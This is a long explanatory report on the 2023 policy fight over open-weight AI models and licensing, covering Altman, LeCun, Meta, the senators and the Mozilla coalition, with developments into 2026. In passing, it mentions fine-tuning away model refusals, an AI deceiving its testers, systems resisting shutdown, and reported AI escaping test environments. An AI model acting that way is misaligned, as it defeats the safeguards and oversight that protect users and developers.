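# Open-source advocates' appeals to governments against extinction-driven AI regulation in late 2023

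## What governments were being asked to do about AI in 2023

In 2023 the governments of the United States, Britain and the European Union were working out how to regulate the largest AI systems, and the technologists who advised them disagreed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with many academic researchers, warned that advanced AI might cause human extinction. Some of them wanted governments to require a licence to build or release the most powerful models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed such rules, as did some investors and startups and a coalition led by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. They feared the rules would end the practice of publishing AI models for anyone to download and leave the technology in the hands of a few companies.

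### Weights, fine-tuning and release

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a prompt into a reply. To train the model, the developer runs it on enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. The weights therefore hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a file of the weights and a suitable computer can run or alter the model. Developers call a large model a foundation model if it has learned from broad data and can serve many different tasks.

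The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs and get outputs back. OpenAI worked this way in 2023. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights. People in the debate usually called this "open-source AI", but the label was disputed because the training data and code often stayed private. Arrangements in between include giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing a model in stages so that problems can come to light early.

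Publishing a model's weights lets anyone fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of new examples, which takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that later studied open weights for the White House, gives the example of adapting a model to a language or culture that the original training data covered poorly. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for malware, a later user can train away the refusals and share the altered copy. Closed models are vulnerable too, because users find prompts that get around the refusals and some developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs. But the owner of a closed model can watch for abuse, close an account or change the model.

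With published weights the developer can do none of this. Users run the model on their own machines, which suits a hospital or a bank that must keep its data private, but the developer cannot see what they do with it. The developer also cannot take the release back. It can remove the file from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but people who already have copies can keep sharing them, for instance over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central control. The NTIA acknowledges that a model's size matters, because people who use very large models are more likely to rent space in commercial data centres, where legal demands are easier to enforce.

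### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). The press release also noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

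The sentence contains no policy, no mention of licences or open models, and no account of how an extinction might come about. As a result, people who agreed on little else signed it, and politicians quoted it in support of quite different plans.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, a few days before the statement appeared, and discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). When the statement appeared, he shared it online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He also said he would raise AI with President Biden in Washington the following week.

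In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI to the European Parliament, then urged members to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. The Act, which the Commission had proposed well before the statement was written, dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, graded by risk. She also wanted an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change.

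Sunak talked about extinction more than any other head of government, but he drew nearly the opposite lesson. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) of 26 October, he quoted the same sentence, told the public not to lose sleep over it, and announced that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Instead of licences, he promised an AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test new models.

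### Altman's case for licences

Altman made the call for licences on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, when he testified to the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Altman's written testimony, published with a transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities".

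Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency to issue licences for any AI project above a certain level of capability, and to revoke them if necessary. He would write safety standards that test for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. He would also require independent experts to audit the results.

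Deciding where to set the threshold was harder. Pressed by Senator Jon Ossoff, Altman said the easiest measure to use would be compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Regulators could set a limit and raise or lower it as algorithms improved. Such a rule is simple to apply because developers can work out their compute in advance, but compute is only an indirect measure of danger, since a more efficient method can produce the same abilities while staying below the threshold. Altman said he would prefer to define the threshold by what a model can do, and offered the off-the-cuff examples of manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

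He also tried to reassure the people who would soon be alarmed, telling Ossoff that a new law should not stop small companies, researchers or smaller-scale open-source models. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, and not for what models could do that day. If he meant what he said, the scheme would not have applied to any open model then in existence. But an open-weight model that crossed the threshold, which Meta had the money to build, would have needed a licence like any other.

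Of the other witnesses, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, wanted a safety review before wide deployment, similar to the one for drugs. But Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. In her written testimony, she compared AI to a wrench, which can help to build a desk or an aeroplane, and said that laws apply to those products rather than to the wrench.

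*Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, said that nobody seemed to have worked out the details of the licensing scheme, and quoted the legal scholar Margot Kaminski as "a little perplexed" by it. It also pointed out that if the worry is an AI skilled at deceiving people, such an AI might well deceive whoever tests it. Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses' to Release New Models* questioned whether the US government could enforce a licence on code that volunteers all over the world write and share. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Vice that the leading companies could use licences to slow down smaller rivals, a suspicion that became central to the open-source case.

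### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

By the time of the hearing, Meta had already lost control over who had access to one of its models. It announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the model as a way for researchers without much computing power to study large language models. The biggest version had 65 billion parameters, or weights. Meta meant to give the files only to approved applicants, but on 3 March, about a week after it began taking requests, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta said it would continue with open research despite the leak, as Fortune reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I.* (2023).

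Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 6 June (US Senate, 2023). In favour of openness, they wrote that outsiders who have the full model can find and fix flaws and do research that closed systems such as GPT-4 do not readily allow, and that incumbents may become harder to dislodge if expertise stays in a few firms. They nevertheless favoured centralised models, "at least at this stage", because a company can correct a centralised model after abuse begins, while an open one remains available to criminals permanently. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a son who needs money, but LLaMA wrote it.

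The senators did not mention extinction in their letter. They were worried about spam, fraud, malware, invasions of privacy and obscene images, so at least some of the pressure on open models in Congress would have existed without the statement of 30 May. Their evidence about LLaMA was thin. They cited people who used it to write Tinder messages, and a chatbot that Stanford researchers built on it and took down after it gave false and troubling answers. The more serious examples involved Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that people had used to make pornographic fakes, and ChatGPT, a closed product.

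The letter ended with a list of questions that Meta had nine days to answer, including how many researchers it had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. The most consequential question was whether Meta had any policy on when a model becomes too capable to release to the public.

Open-source developers took the letter as a threat, as VentureBeat reported in *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source AI*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called it "politics of intimidation", in which senators could pressure Meta, and then the sites that host open models, without passing any law. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam. But he pointed out that it was much smaller than the best closed models,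 and that an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since published a better one, so LLaMA's release had changed little. His argument was about marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

Meta went ahead with the release of Llama 2 in July 2023, this time offering the weights for commercial use as well as research, under a licence with some restrictions. At a hearing on 25 July, Blumenthal acknowledged that the new version came with more documentation of safety work, but he still suspected that business considerations were driving Meta's decisions (rough transcript in Digital Watch, *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, 2023).

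### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September the two senators published an outline for legislation, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to file information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting of harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to guard against capture by the industry.

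The senators' outline went further than Altman had. He had spoken of future systems and of room for open-source work, but the senators' example was a product already on sale. Their outline had no exemption for open models or small developers, and it proposed export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China and Russia, which would be hard to reconcile with letting anyone download a model.

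The licence conditions are more or less neutral between open and closed developers until a model is released. Meta can test a model and document its data as well as OpenAI can. After release, the conditions are harder for an open developer to meet. It cannot see how people use its model, so it learns of harmful incidents only by chance or from the news. If a new risk appears, it cannot correct the copies on other people's computers. Someone may fine-tune away the refusals, so the version in circulation may not be the one that examiners tested. The copies also keep working if the oversight body withdraws the licence.

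Amodei had described the same problem to the subcommittee in July. He said a company that controls its model can monitor its use, alter it and revoke a user's access, but after an uncontrolled release "it's entirely out of your hands". He thought the open models published so far carried fairly limited risks, but he worried about those two or three years away. At the same hearing, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted regulators to be able to force a recall of any system that broke the rules until its maker could show that it would never happen again. Downloaded weights cannot be recalled. Imposing duties of this kind would have meant either writing lighter ones for open models or accepting that a licence requirement would effectively ban open release above the threshold, and the framework did not settle which.

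Congress did not enact the licensing proposal. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* still listed it as a proposal in September 2024. A year later, the senators behind it introduced a bill to keep advanced models off the market until they met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). In the autumn of 2023, nobody knew that licensing would stall. On 30 October, President Biden signed an Executive Order on AI that directed the NTIA to study open weights. The Mozilla coalition published its statement the next day, and the British government's AI safety summit began at Bletchley Park on 1 November.

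## Meta and Yann LeCun's case for open models

Yann LeCun made the fullest case for open models on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit, in testimony to the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. His scientific standing made him hard for senators to dismiss as a company spokesman. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the extinction statement. He had created Meta's AI research division in 2013, but he told the committee that his job did not involve developing products or policies.

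### The testimony to the Senate

LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, began by saying that language models had little ability to reason and that their fluency made them look more intelligent than they were, though he admitted that their success had surprised people in the field, himself included. He said that a child quickly learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which no robot could yet do. He expected some people to use AI for phishing and misinformation, as criminals had used earlier technologies. He thought two issues, safety and access, would define the coming years, and he proposed sharing current models openly as a way to start addressing both.

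His safety argument relies on outside testing. If a company publishes a model, researchers and developers everywhere can examine it, find weaknesses the company's staff missed, and work on fixes in public. LeCun pointed to the software that runs the internet, such as the Linux operating system and the Apache web server, which anyone can inspect and improve. The comparison works better for finding faults than for fixing them. When someone finds a security flaw in Linux, the maintainers correct the code and users install the update because the flaw puts them at risk. If someone finds that a model gives useful help with a crime, Meta can train a safer version, but criminals have reason to keep using the old one.

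LeCun said published models give businesses and researchers tools they would struggle to build themselves. He expected the best AI to matter more and more to the prospects of individuals, companies and economies.

He also wanted a shared industry standard. Instead of dozens of companies each building their own model, he said, an industry could grow on top of one open model, as it had on the internet of 1992. This conflicts with his other arguments more than he acknowledged, because a single standard model is itself a kind of concentration, and in 2023 the obvious candidate was Meta's. He spelled out his answer only in later speeches, saying that many groups would fine-tune the common model in different ways, so users would still have a choice.

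LeCun's last argument was the one most likely to appeal to an intelligence committee. He wanted American companies to lead so that the world's foundation models would reflect American values. He said that by releasing current tools openly, the United States could improve its models faster than others, "including potential adversaries", could obtain and build on them. But a Chinese laboratory can download the weights on the same day as an American one, so the argument depends on American developers making better use of a public model than anyone else does. The only evidence he gave for this was the country's strong record in AI and its dynamic economy.

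LeCun argued that open sourcing has benefits but conceded that this "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced", and he saw a role for proprietary models too. He did not say which models should stay closed or who should decide. Since Altman had proposed licences only for models above a high threshold, their positions were closer than they sounded in public. Both thought some models might be unsuitable for release, but they disagreed over whether a government or the developer should decide.

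LeCun mentioned neither extinction nor licences in his written testimony. He came closest to attacking a proposal when he said that American frameworks could offer an alternative to "approaches that are designed to curtail American innovation". He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements, safety measures and standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He also endorsed the voluntary commitments the White House had announced on 21 July and described them as an emerging consensus across the industry.

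Kahn (2023) reported in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge* that the other signatories of those commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models before release, partly with independent experts. They also promised to protect unreleased weights from theft and to release weights only deliberately and after considering the security risks. The promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and the government could not enforce them. Kahn asked Meta how it could reconcile the pledge on weights with giving weights away. A spokesperson repeated that an open community would find and fix vulnerabilities, and said Meta had tested Llama 2 with outside partners. Kahn concluded that Meta would simply say it had considered the risks each time it published a model. He objected that users could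 still remove the safeguards.

### What Meta put in writing

Meta had been collecting allies since July, when it published a statement with about a hundred signatories to back Llama 2, titled *Statement of Support for Meta's Open Approach to Today's AI*. The three-sentence text praises "an open innovation approach to AI", which it links to visibility, scrutiny and trust, and says that opening "today's Llama models" will let everyone benefit. The word "today's" appears in both the title and the text, so the signatories were not endorsing the release of Meta's future models.

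Many of the signatories stood to gain financially. Seven worked at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and others were executives at Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which sell chips for running AI models regardless of who makes the models. Start-up founders who wanted to build products on a free model signed too. The list also included university researchers from Berkeley, Harvard, Kinshasa, Pretoria and Bombay, and digital-rights and internet groups in Africa, whose reasons for wanting access went well beyond commercial gain. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI and later head of Meta's AI work, also signed.

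Company executives also played down what the models could do. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, called them "quite stupid" (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually…*). If he was right, publishing the models posed little danger.

Meta was more cautious with the British government, which had asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The companies published their answers on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Meta (2023) wrote that it had tested whether Llama 2 could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings were "marginal and were mitigated". It had also submitted the model to the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas, where more than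 2,500 hackers probed it alongside models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others. Like LeCun, Meta accepted that not every model suited an open-source licence. It promised to treat the unreleased weights of its most advanced models as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who needed it for their work, and watch for insiders who might steal them.

The submission is weakest on what happens after release. When the government asked about monitoring for patterns of misuse, Meta replied "See response above", referring to an answer that describes how the public can report bugs, risky outputs and violations of Llama's terms. Such reports are useful, but people who use Llama to write scam messages will not report themselves. Since an open-weight developer cannot monitor its users, LeCun's case had to depend on the harm being small or on other people being able to defend against it.

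### The October accusations

LeCun was much blunter with journalists than he had been with senators. He told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive", in an interview that PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* dates to 19 October. He said that leading companies suffered from a "superiority complex" and believed that only they could be trusted with AI. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he said. Regulatory capture means that established firms shape an industry's rules to their own advantage.

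In the same interview he called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous". He had not changed his mind since the Senate hearing. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) had reported in June that he considered an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". He seems to have chosen to leave the subject out of his testimony, perhaps because the committee was more interested in adversaries than extinction.

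LeCun told the Financial Times that existing models did not understand the world and could not plan or really reason. No car could yet teach itself to drive in about 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. He thought the debate was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat, and compared it to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before they existed. He also said that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, citing Einstein as a brilliant man who was neither rich nor powerful. He expected machines to surpass people in most domains one day, but thought their designers could keep them under control by building in a "moral character", much as societies govern people by law.

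The Einstein example answers only a crude version of the worry. Stuart Russell and others who take extinction seriously argue that a system could pursue almost any goal better if it had more resources and nobody switched it off, so a capable system might resist control even if it did not want power for its own sake. The comparison with law is especially weak for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights could remove a model's moral character, just as people already removed refusals. LeCun's argument from the limits of current models was stronger. It gave a good reason not to restrict the models of 2023, but no way to tell when that reason would no longer apply.

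On Sunday 29 October, the day before President Biden signed the Executive Order, Max Tegmark, a physicist who had campaigned for a pause in AI development, thanked Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen on X for taking the extinction arguments seriously. He added that nobody could refute those arguments "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied, in a post that DailyAI reproduced, that "Altman, Hassabis, and Amodei are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment", and accused the three of attempting regulatory capture. He also said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research.

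Later in the post, LeCun warned that if the campaign succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, an outcome he thought Tegmark himself would call a catastrophe. He wrote that regulation would drive open-source AI out of existence and leave firms on the American West Coast and in China in control of what people see and read, with consequences for democracy and cultural diversity. "This is what keeps me up at night", he added, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. He has raised the same concern about who controls information in nearly everything he has said on the subject since.

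LeCun also suggested that asking for rules on AI research implied that the researchers were incompetent, reckless or evil. This is a poor argument. Governments regulate drug trials and aircraft design without assuming that chemists and engineers are wicked. They do so because competent people make mistakes and some harms fall on people who had no say.

### The replies

On Tuesday 31 October, Demis Hassabis told CNBC, "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann". NBC Chicago carried the story as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He divided the risks into present harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of keeping very capable systems under control. He said misuse was a question of proliferation and access, the closest he came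 to discussing open models. He did not want the conversation about superintelligent AI to start only when something dangerous was about to happen.

LeCun's comparison with jet airliners and Hassabis's warning against waiting until the eve of danger both concerned when to regulate AI. Neither man thought the models of 2023 could end humanity. LeCun thought nobody could write sensible rules for a machine that did not yet exist, while Hassabis thought a government that waited for the machine would act too late. Hassabis said little about the charge against him, that the rules he wanted would suit Google DeepMind.

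Altman and Amodei do not seem to have replied publicly. Their Senate testimony earlier that year does not fit the accusation very well. Altman had said that a new law should not stop smaller open-source models, and Amodei had described the risks of the open models published so far as fairly limited. None of the three had publicly asked for a ban on open research. But Altman had asked for licences, and a licence with recall or monitoring duties could have kept the strongest models closed, whatever he intended. CNBC also reported that DeepMind was closely informing the British government before the summit. LeCun could therefore show that his rivals sought influence and would benefit from some of the rules under discussion, but he did not show that they were insincere about the danger.

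Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, had said that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, which did not fit Ng's theory. He also mocked the safety argument for openness by suggesting that people should "open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer". LeCun then softened the charge against his old colleagues, writing that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to restrict access to AI. That version is more plausible because the scientists could be honest and the companies could still find their warnings convenient, but it does not settle whether the warnings are true.

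On the same day, LeCun wrote that "at least *one* Big Tech company" was open-sourcing models and "not lying about AI existential risk". He signed the Mozilla coalition's statement and later the investors' letter to Biden.

LeCun clarified his position on 1 November, the first day of the summit. He wrote that regulating products was fine, and even necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance, but that he opposed regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". This is why he could support red-teaming standards in September and denounce regulation in October. But most of the dispute over open models was about publishing their weights, which is hard to classify as either research or a product. It is research to a university, but the supply of a component to a company that builds the model into an app.

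### Who was lobbying, and why Meta gave models away

Meta was lobbying too. *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023), an Associated Press report carried in December by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, described companies in both camps as pressing hard for rules that suited them. American law requires companies to report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which topics they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each. Meta had lobbied for years on privacy, competition and children's safety, so its total would be little guide to how much it spent on open models, and the same is true of Google.

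Meta also had commercial reasons for its position. OpenAI sold access to its models, and a free rival of similar quality would cut into that income. Meta earned its money mainly from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and it wanted AI for those services whether or not anyone paid for the model. Giving the weights away lost it few sales and put pressure on its rivals' prices. Meta could also use the improvements and tools that outside developers would make for the model.

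The Decoder compared the plan with Android, the phone operating system that Google distributes free. If developers everywhere built on Llama, Meta could sell additional services around it and would have influence over the industry standard. LeCun praised such a standard to senators as a public good, but it would also have given his employer a strong business position. The Decoder nevertheless thought LeCun was expressing his own beliefs, since he could have worked almost anywhere and may have talked Meta into openness.

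Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including AMD, Intel, Oracle, Hugging Face, Stability AI, the Linux Foundation, CERN, NASA, the US National Science Foundation and many universities. The members planned to build safety tests and tools, support open foundation models, train people in AI skills, and inform the public and policymakers about AI. They also wanted to promote "precision regulation", as Christina Montgomery of IBM had in May when she asked the Senate for rules on particular uses of AI. Clegg said the alliance would help people make progress "whether models are shared openly or not", a milder position than LeCun's.

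Lazzaro (2023) pointed out in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not members. The alliance also had no definition of "open". Sriram Raghavan of IBM told her that a working group would develop one, perhaps with several levels of openness. The lack of a definition was convenient for Meta, because researchers had that summer called its description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Lazzaro asked whether the alliance might help incumbents, though she thought the universities and public bodies gave it some balance. The mixed membership made it more than a front for Meta, but also meant that a government hearing from the alliance might be hearing from a physics laboratory, a chip seller and a social media company that agreed for quite different reasons.

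### Where Meta and LeCun stand now

Meta later turned to closed models and has since only partly returned to open ones. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word manifesto arguing that the greatest danger from AI is that one government or company gains too much power over it, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing, which is close to what LeCun had written in October 2023. He also warned that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign rivals. He said that Meta would resume publishing some models, and that its independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them.

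The larger of these releases came on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, more than twelve times as many as the largest version of the original LLaMA. It uses 42 billion of them at a time. Two desktop computers can run it, so a user needs no data centre and no permission. Meta gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and said the model had met the release thresholds in the company's own risk framework. The licence lets many developers use it free but sets some commercial terms. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) treated the release as a change of direction.

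Meta withheld its stronger model, Muse Wonder. According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang explained that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Wang had signed the 2023 statement, but he did not contradict it, since it covered only the Llama models of the day. Meta did not break a promise either, because both LeCun and the company had said in 2023 that some models should stay closed. But the policy does weaken the broader claims for openness. If open release makes models safer, the most powerful model most needs outside testing, yet Meta now cites security as a reason for withholding it. Wang also expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomed this, whereas LeCun had told senators that openness would keep America ahead of its adversaries.

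LeCun no longer works for Meta. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* described him as the company's outgoing researcher in covering another public argument with Hassabis. He still distrusts the people who sell AI, and said in May 2026 that company chiefs have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" and that talk of extinction was making some high-school students depressed (Fortune, 2026).

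LeCun restated the whole case in a 2026 speech at UN Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He said that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants, and that no assistant is free of bias. If a handful of American and Chinese companies supply them all, he argued, languages, cultures and political opinions will suffer. He wanted open models that anyone could fine-tune, for the same reason that a democracy needs a varied press. He called the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes "very widely overstated". He also called restricting access to AI on security grounds "medieval obscurantism" and compared it to restricting the printing press in the 15th century.

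This time LeCun had a plan for building such a model without a company like Meta. He and colleagues at the AI Alliance, by then a non-profit, had started Project Tapestry. Each participating country, university or company trains on its own computers with its own data, such as digitised books in its own language. It shares only the updated weights, which the project combines into a common model. Each participant can then fine-tune that model for its own population. LeCun said he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to take an important part in such an effort, but "that didn't quite fly". The project held its first workshop in Paris in early May, with participants from Europe, the Emirates, India, Japan, Korea and elsewhere. LeCun acknowledged that getting everyone to work together would be hard, and said it would go faster with political support.

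He still makes the same argument now that Meta no longer pays him, which is good evidence that he believed it in 2023. He has had to revise his technical judgement more. He told the Financial Times in 2023 that models could not really reason, but he told the UN audience that they were smart in two special areas, coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. He still held that they deal badly with the physical world and that human-level intelligence was more than two or three years away. His new company is working on systems meant to do better. His reassurance about what models cannot do now covers less of the danger than when he first gave it, because a model can break into a computer network without being able to handle physical tasks. By August 2026, Axios was writing of AI that had broken out of its test environments and created new viruses.

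## The Mozilla statement and the coalition behind it

LeCun also signed the broadest appeal of that autumn, which Mozilla and Columbia University organised just before the Bletchley summit. Meta's staff were a small part of the coalition, and some other members had spent years criticising companies like Meta.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* is about 360 words long and undated. Mozilla's *Charging ahead on AI openness and safety* (2024) places it in October 2023, before the summit, and two of the organisers wrote on 7 November that they had signed it the week before. Only the last days of October fit both accounts, which is consistent with a release on 31 October, the day after President Biden signed the Executive Order.

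On 2 November, *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit* (Wodecki, 2023) reported about 150 signatories besides LeCun and Andrew Ng. Five days later there were more than 1,500, and the total eventually reached 1,821. Mozilla described them as "leading experts and community members", so the total mostly shows that the text was popular. The coalition's makeup is clearer from the 82 names that Mozilla put at the top of the page.

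### The argument, claim by claim

In the opening lines, the signatories wrote that people need openness, transparency and broad access to "mitigate" the harms of AI, and that this "needs to be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety had used almost the same words in its May statement on extinction, and the similarity was probably deliberate. The signatories referred to "society-scale harm" without saying how likely it was, and they did not mention extinction. People who took extinction seriously could therefore sign alongside LeCun, who found the idea preposterous.

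They then conceded that criminals can abuse open models and that developers without the right skills can deploy them badly, but answered that the same is true of proprietary technology. This is correct, but it does not show that open and proprietary models are equally dangerous, since nobody can revoke a criminal's access to weights that have already been downloaded. A week later, Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, and Camille François of Columbia went further in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), writing that proprietary technologies are "just as likely to be abused". They cited the history of the internet as evidence and gave no figures.

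The signatories also said they had seen "time and time again" that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, but they gave no example. Surman and François mentioned critical bugs that outsiders had found in open-source tools for building AI, but those were faults in ordinary software, which the maintainers could fix with an update.

*AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to the US Senate dated 8 November (Surman 2023), gives a better example. Researchers had used open models to develop a method for testing chatbots' safety filters, and the method also worked on popular closed products. The case supports the signatories because outsiders found a weakness in products whose weights they could not see. It also supports their opponents, because a criminal with the same open models could have found what Surman himself called "a potential vector of attack".

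In the statement's sharpest sentence, the signatories called the idea that tight, proprietary control of foundation models is "the only path" to safety "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Hardly anyone in the debate held that view. Altman had told senators that a new law should leave room for smaller open-source models, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had preferred centralised models only "at this stage". A reader could agree with the signatories on this point and still want to keep the most powerful models closed.

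The signatories warned that rushing towards "the wrong kind" of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. They did not say which kind was wrong, which makes the claim close to a truism, and the statement does not contain the word "licence". Surman was more specific in his Senate submission, saying that a restrictive licensing regime would make a few dominant companies "AI's gatekeepers" and disadvantage start-ups, smaller firms and open-source developers.

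The signatories ended by saying that openness would help independent researchers understand the risks, help regulators monitor large AI systems, and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. But a government could get the first two benefits without anyone publishing weights, by requiring OpenAI to give vetted researchers access to a model or by giving its own inspectors the right to examine one. Only the new companies clearly need weights that anyone can download and use commercially. The case for open weights, as opposed to openness in general, therefore rests more on competition than on safety, although the statement's title and its closing line, that openness is "an antidote, not a poison", are about safety.

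The signatories asked for investment in "a spectrum of approaches", from open source to open science, but did not say how much or which government should pay. They did not propose a law or object to any particular bill. They also acknowledged that they had different views on how open-source AI "should be managed and released", a question governments were trying to answer.

### Who signed, and what divided them

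Eight of the 82 signatories listed Mozilla or one of its programmes as their affiliation. Two worked at Meta: LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran its AI research laboratory. Three were from Mistral, a Paris start-up that had released its first open-weight model in September. They included its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Anjney Midha was an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, and others worked at Hugging Face and at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its models. None of the signatories listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Microsoft as an affiliation.

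Some signatories near the top of the list, though, had no model to sell. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, were known for showing that commercial facial-analysis systems worked worse on women and on people with darker skin. Amba Kak ran the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Alondra Nelson had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The security expert Bruce Schneier, the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales, and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa also signed.

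Two signatories were serving ministers. Jean-Noël Barrot was digital minister in France, where Mistral was the main hope of the national AI industry, and Audrey Tang was digital minister in Taiwan. Their signatures showed that some people in government already agreed with the coalition, but did not commit either government to a policy.

The members could agree on openness because they wanted different things from it. Meta and Mistral wanted to keep publishing weights without needing permission. Start-up investors benefit when their companies can build on a free model instead of paying OpenAI. Buolamwini and Raji had tested companies' products without being invited to, and for people who do that work, openness mainly means that outsiders can examine systems that affect the public. A law forcing the owners of closed models to give them access would provide much of what they wanted, but it would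 not help Mistral publish its weights.

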